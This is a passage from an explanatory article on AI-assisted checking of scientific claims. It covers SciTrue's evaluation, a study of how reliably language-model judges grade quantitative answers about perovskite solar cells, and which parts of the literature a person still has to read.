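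The annotators also checked SciTrue's overall verdicts and passed 97.8% of them. They judged only whether each verdict matched SciTrue's own summary, not whether it matched the scientific literature. A summary of five articles can be accurate and still omit a sixth that contradicts them. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that SciTrue attributes statements correctly, but it provides none about how well SciTrue verifies consensus.

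### How reliable model judges are as checkers

Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade ten of the claims by the same criteria, and its grades correlated only weakly with the annotators'. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, November 2026) reports a larger test of model judges. It used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which are made from crystals that are cheap to produce. Some questions required a figure from a single paper, while others required a count, a median or a trend across many papers. The researchers could calculate the right answers from a database of 45,441 devices, without relying on anyone's opinion.

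Six systems built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three models then judged each answer under three conditions: given the calculated answer, given the material that the answering system had retrieved, and given only the question.

| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Agreed with the calculated result | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
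|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Calculated answer | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Calculated answer | 88.4% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 55.2% | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calculated answer | 85.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
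| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 49.2% | 58.0% | 22.4% |

When given the calculated answer, Opus only had to compare two results, and it did so almost perfectly. Someone checking a support statement rarely has a calculated answer. When given the retrieved material, Opus agreed with the calculated result 86.1% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have scored 79.6%. Only about 66% of the answers Opus accepted in this condition were correct.

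Comparing only the totals can make a judge look accurate despite these errors. With the retrieved material, Opus judged 20.8% of the answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

Retrieved passages helped Opus so little partly because eight passages cannot confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. But even on questions about a single paper, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. Han and colleagues explain that such papers list many devices, including controls and early versions, so a passage can contain the figure in the answer without showing that it belongs to the device in the question. A paper on brain volumes can cause the same problem if it reports several patient groups.

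One of the six systems answered by writing database queries, and Opus accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers when it saw only the question. This fell to 26.0% when Opus saw the queries and their results, because it could then spot some of the mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of the requested median. A person can look for similar mistakes in a saved search record.

The results show that a model's approval should not be the last step when nobody has an independent answer to compare against. They do not measure how well an agent would check the same answers, because the judges in this test, unlike ProClaim, could not search for more evidence.

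### What a person still has to read

Software can often read only a paper's abstract because the rest is behind a paywall. In the CSK example, the abstract gives the right direction of the effect, so someone who read only abstracts would have reached the right verdict. But they would have missed the Tyr416 result, which is in the body of the paper and is the evidence most likely to be used against that verdict.

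Uneven indexing is harder to notice because search results don't show which papers are missing. SciTrue can find only what Semantic Scholar covers, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage varies between disciplines. For older or regional topics, a researcher should also search a specialist database and follow up the references in the papers already found.

A literature search misses unpublished studies, and researchers are less likely to publish null results than positive ones. This pattern, known as *publication bias*, can make an effect look better supported than it is. It may help explain why the negative findings in ExTRI usually rest on a single paper, though it could also be that few scientists repeat a negative experiment. Either way, counting papers favours the positive side. For medical treatments, trial registries can reveal completed studies with unpublished results.

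Software can do much of the searching, reference matching and first selection of passages. A person should still read every passage that decides the verdict, along with the methods and results around it and any figure the claim depends on. If the statement is that no study exists, the person should check the search record instead, as with a claim of novelty. When there is time to read only one paper in full, the strongest one against the expected verdict is usually the best choice, because it is the most likely to change that verdict.
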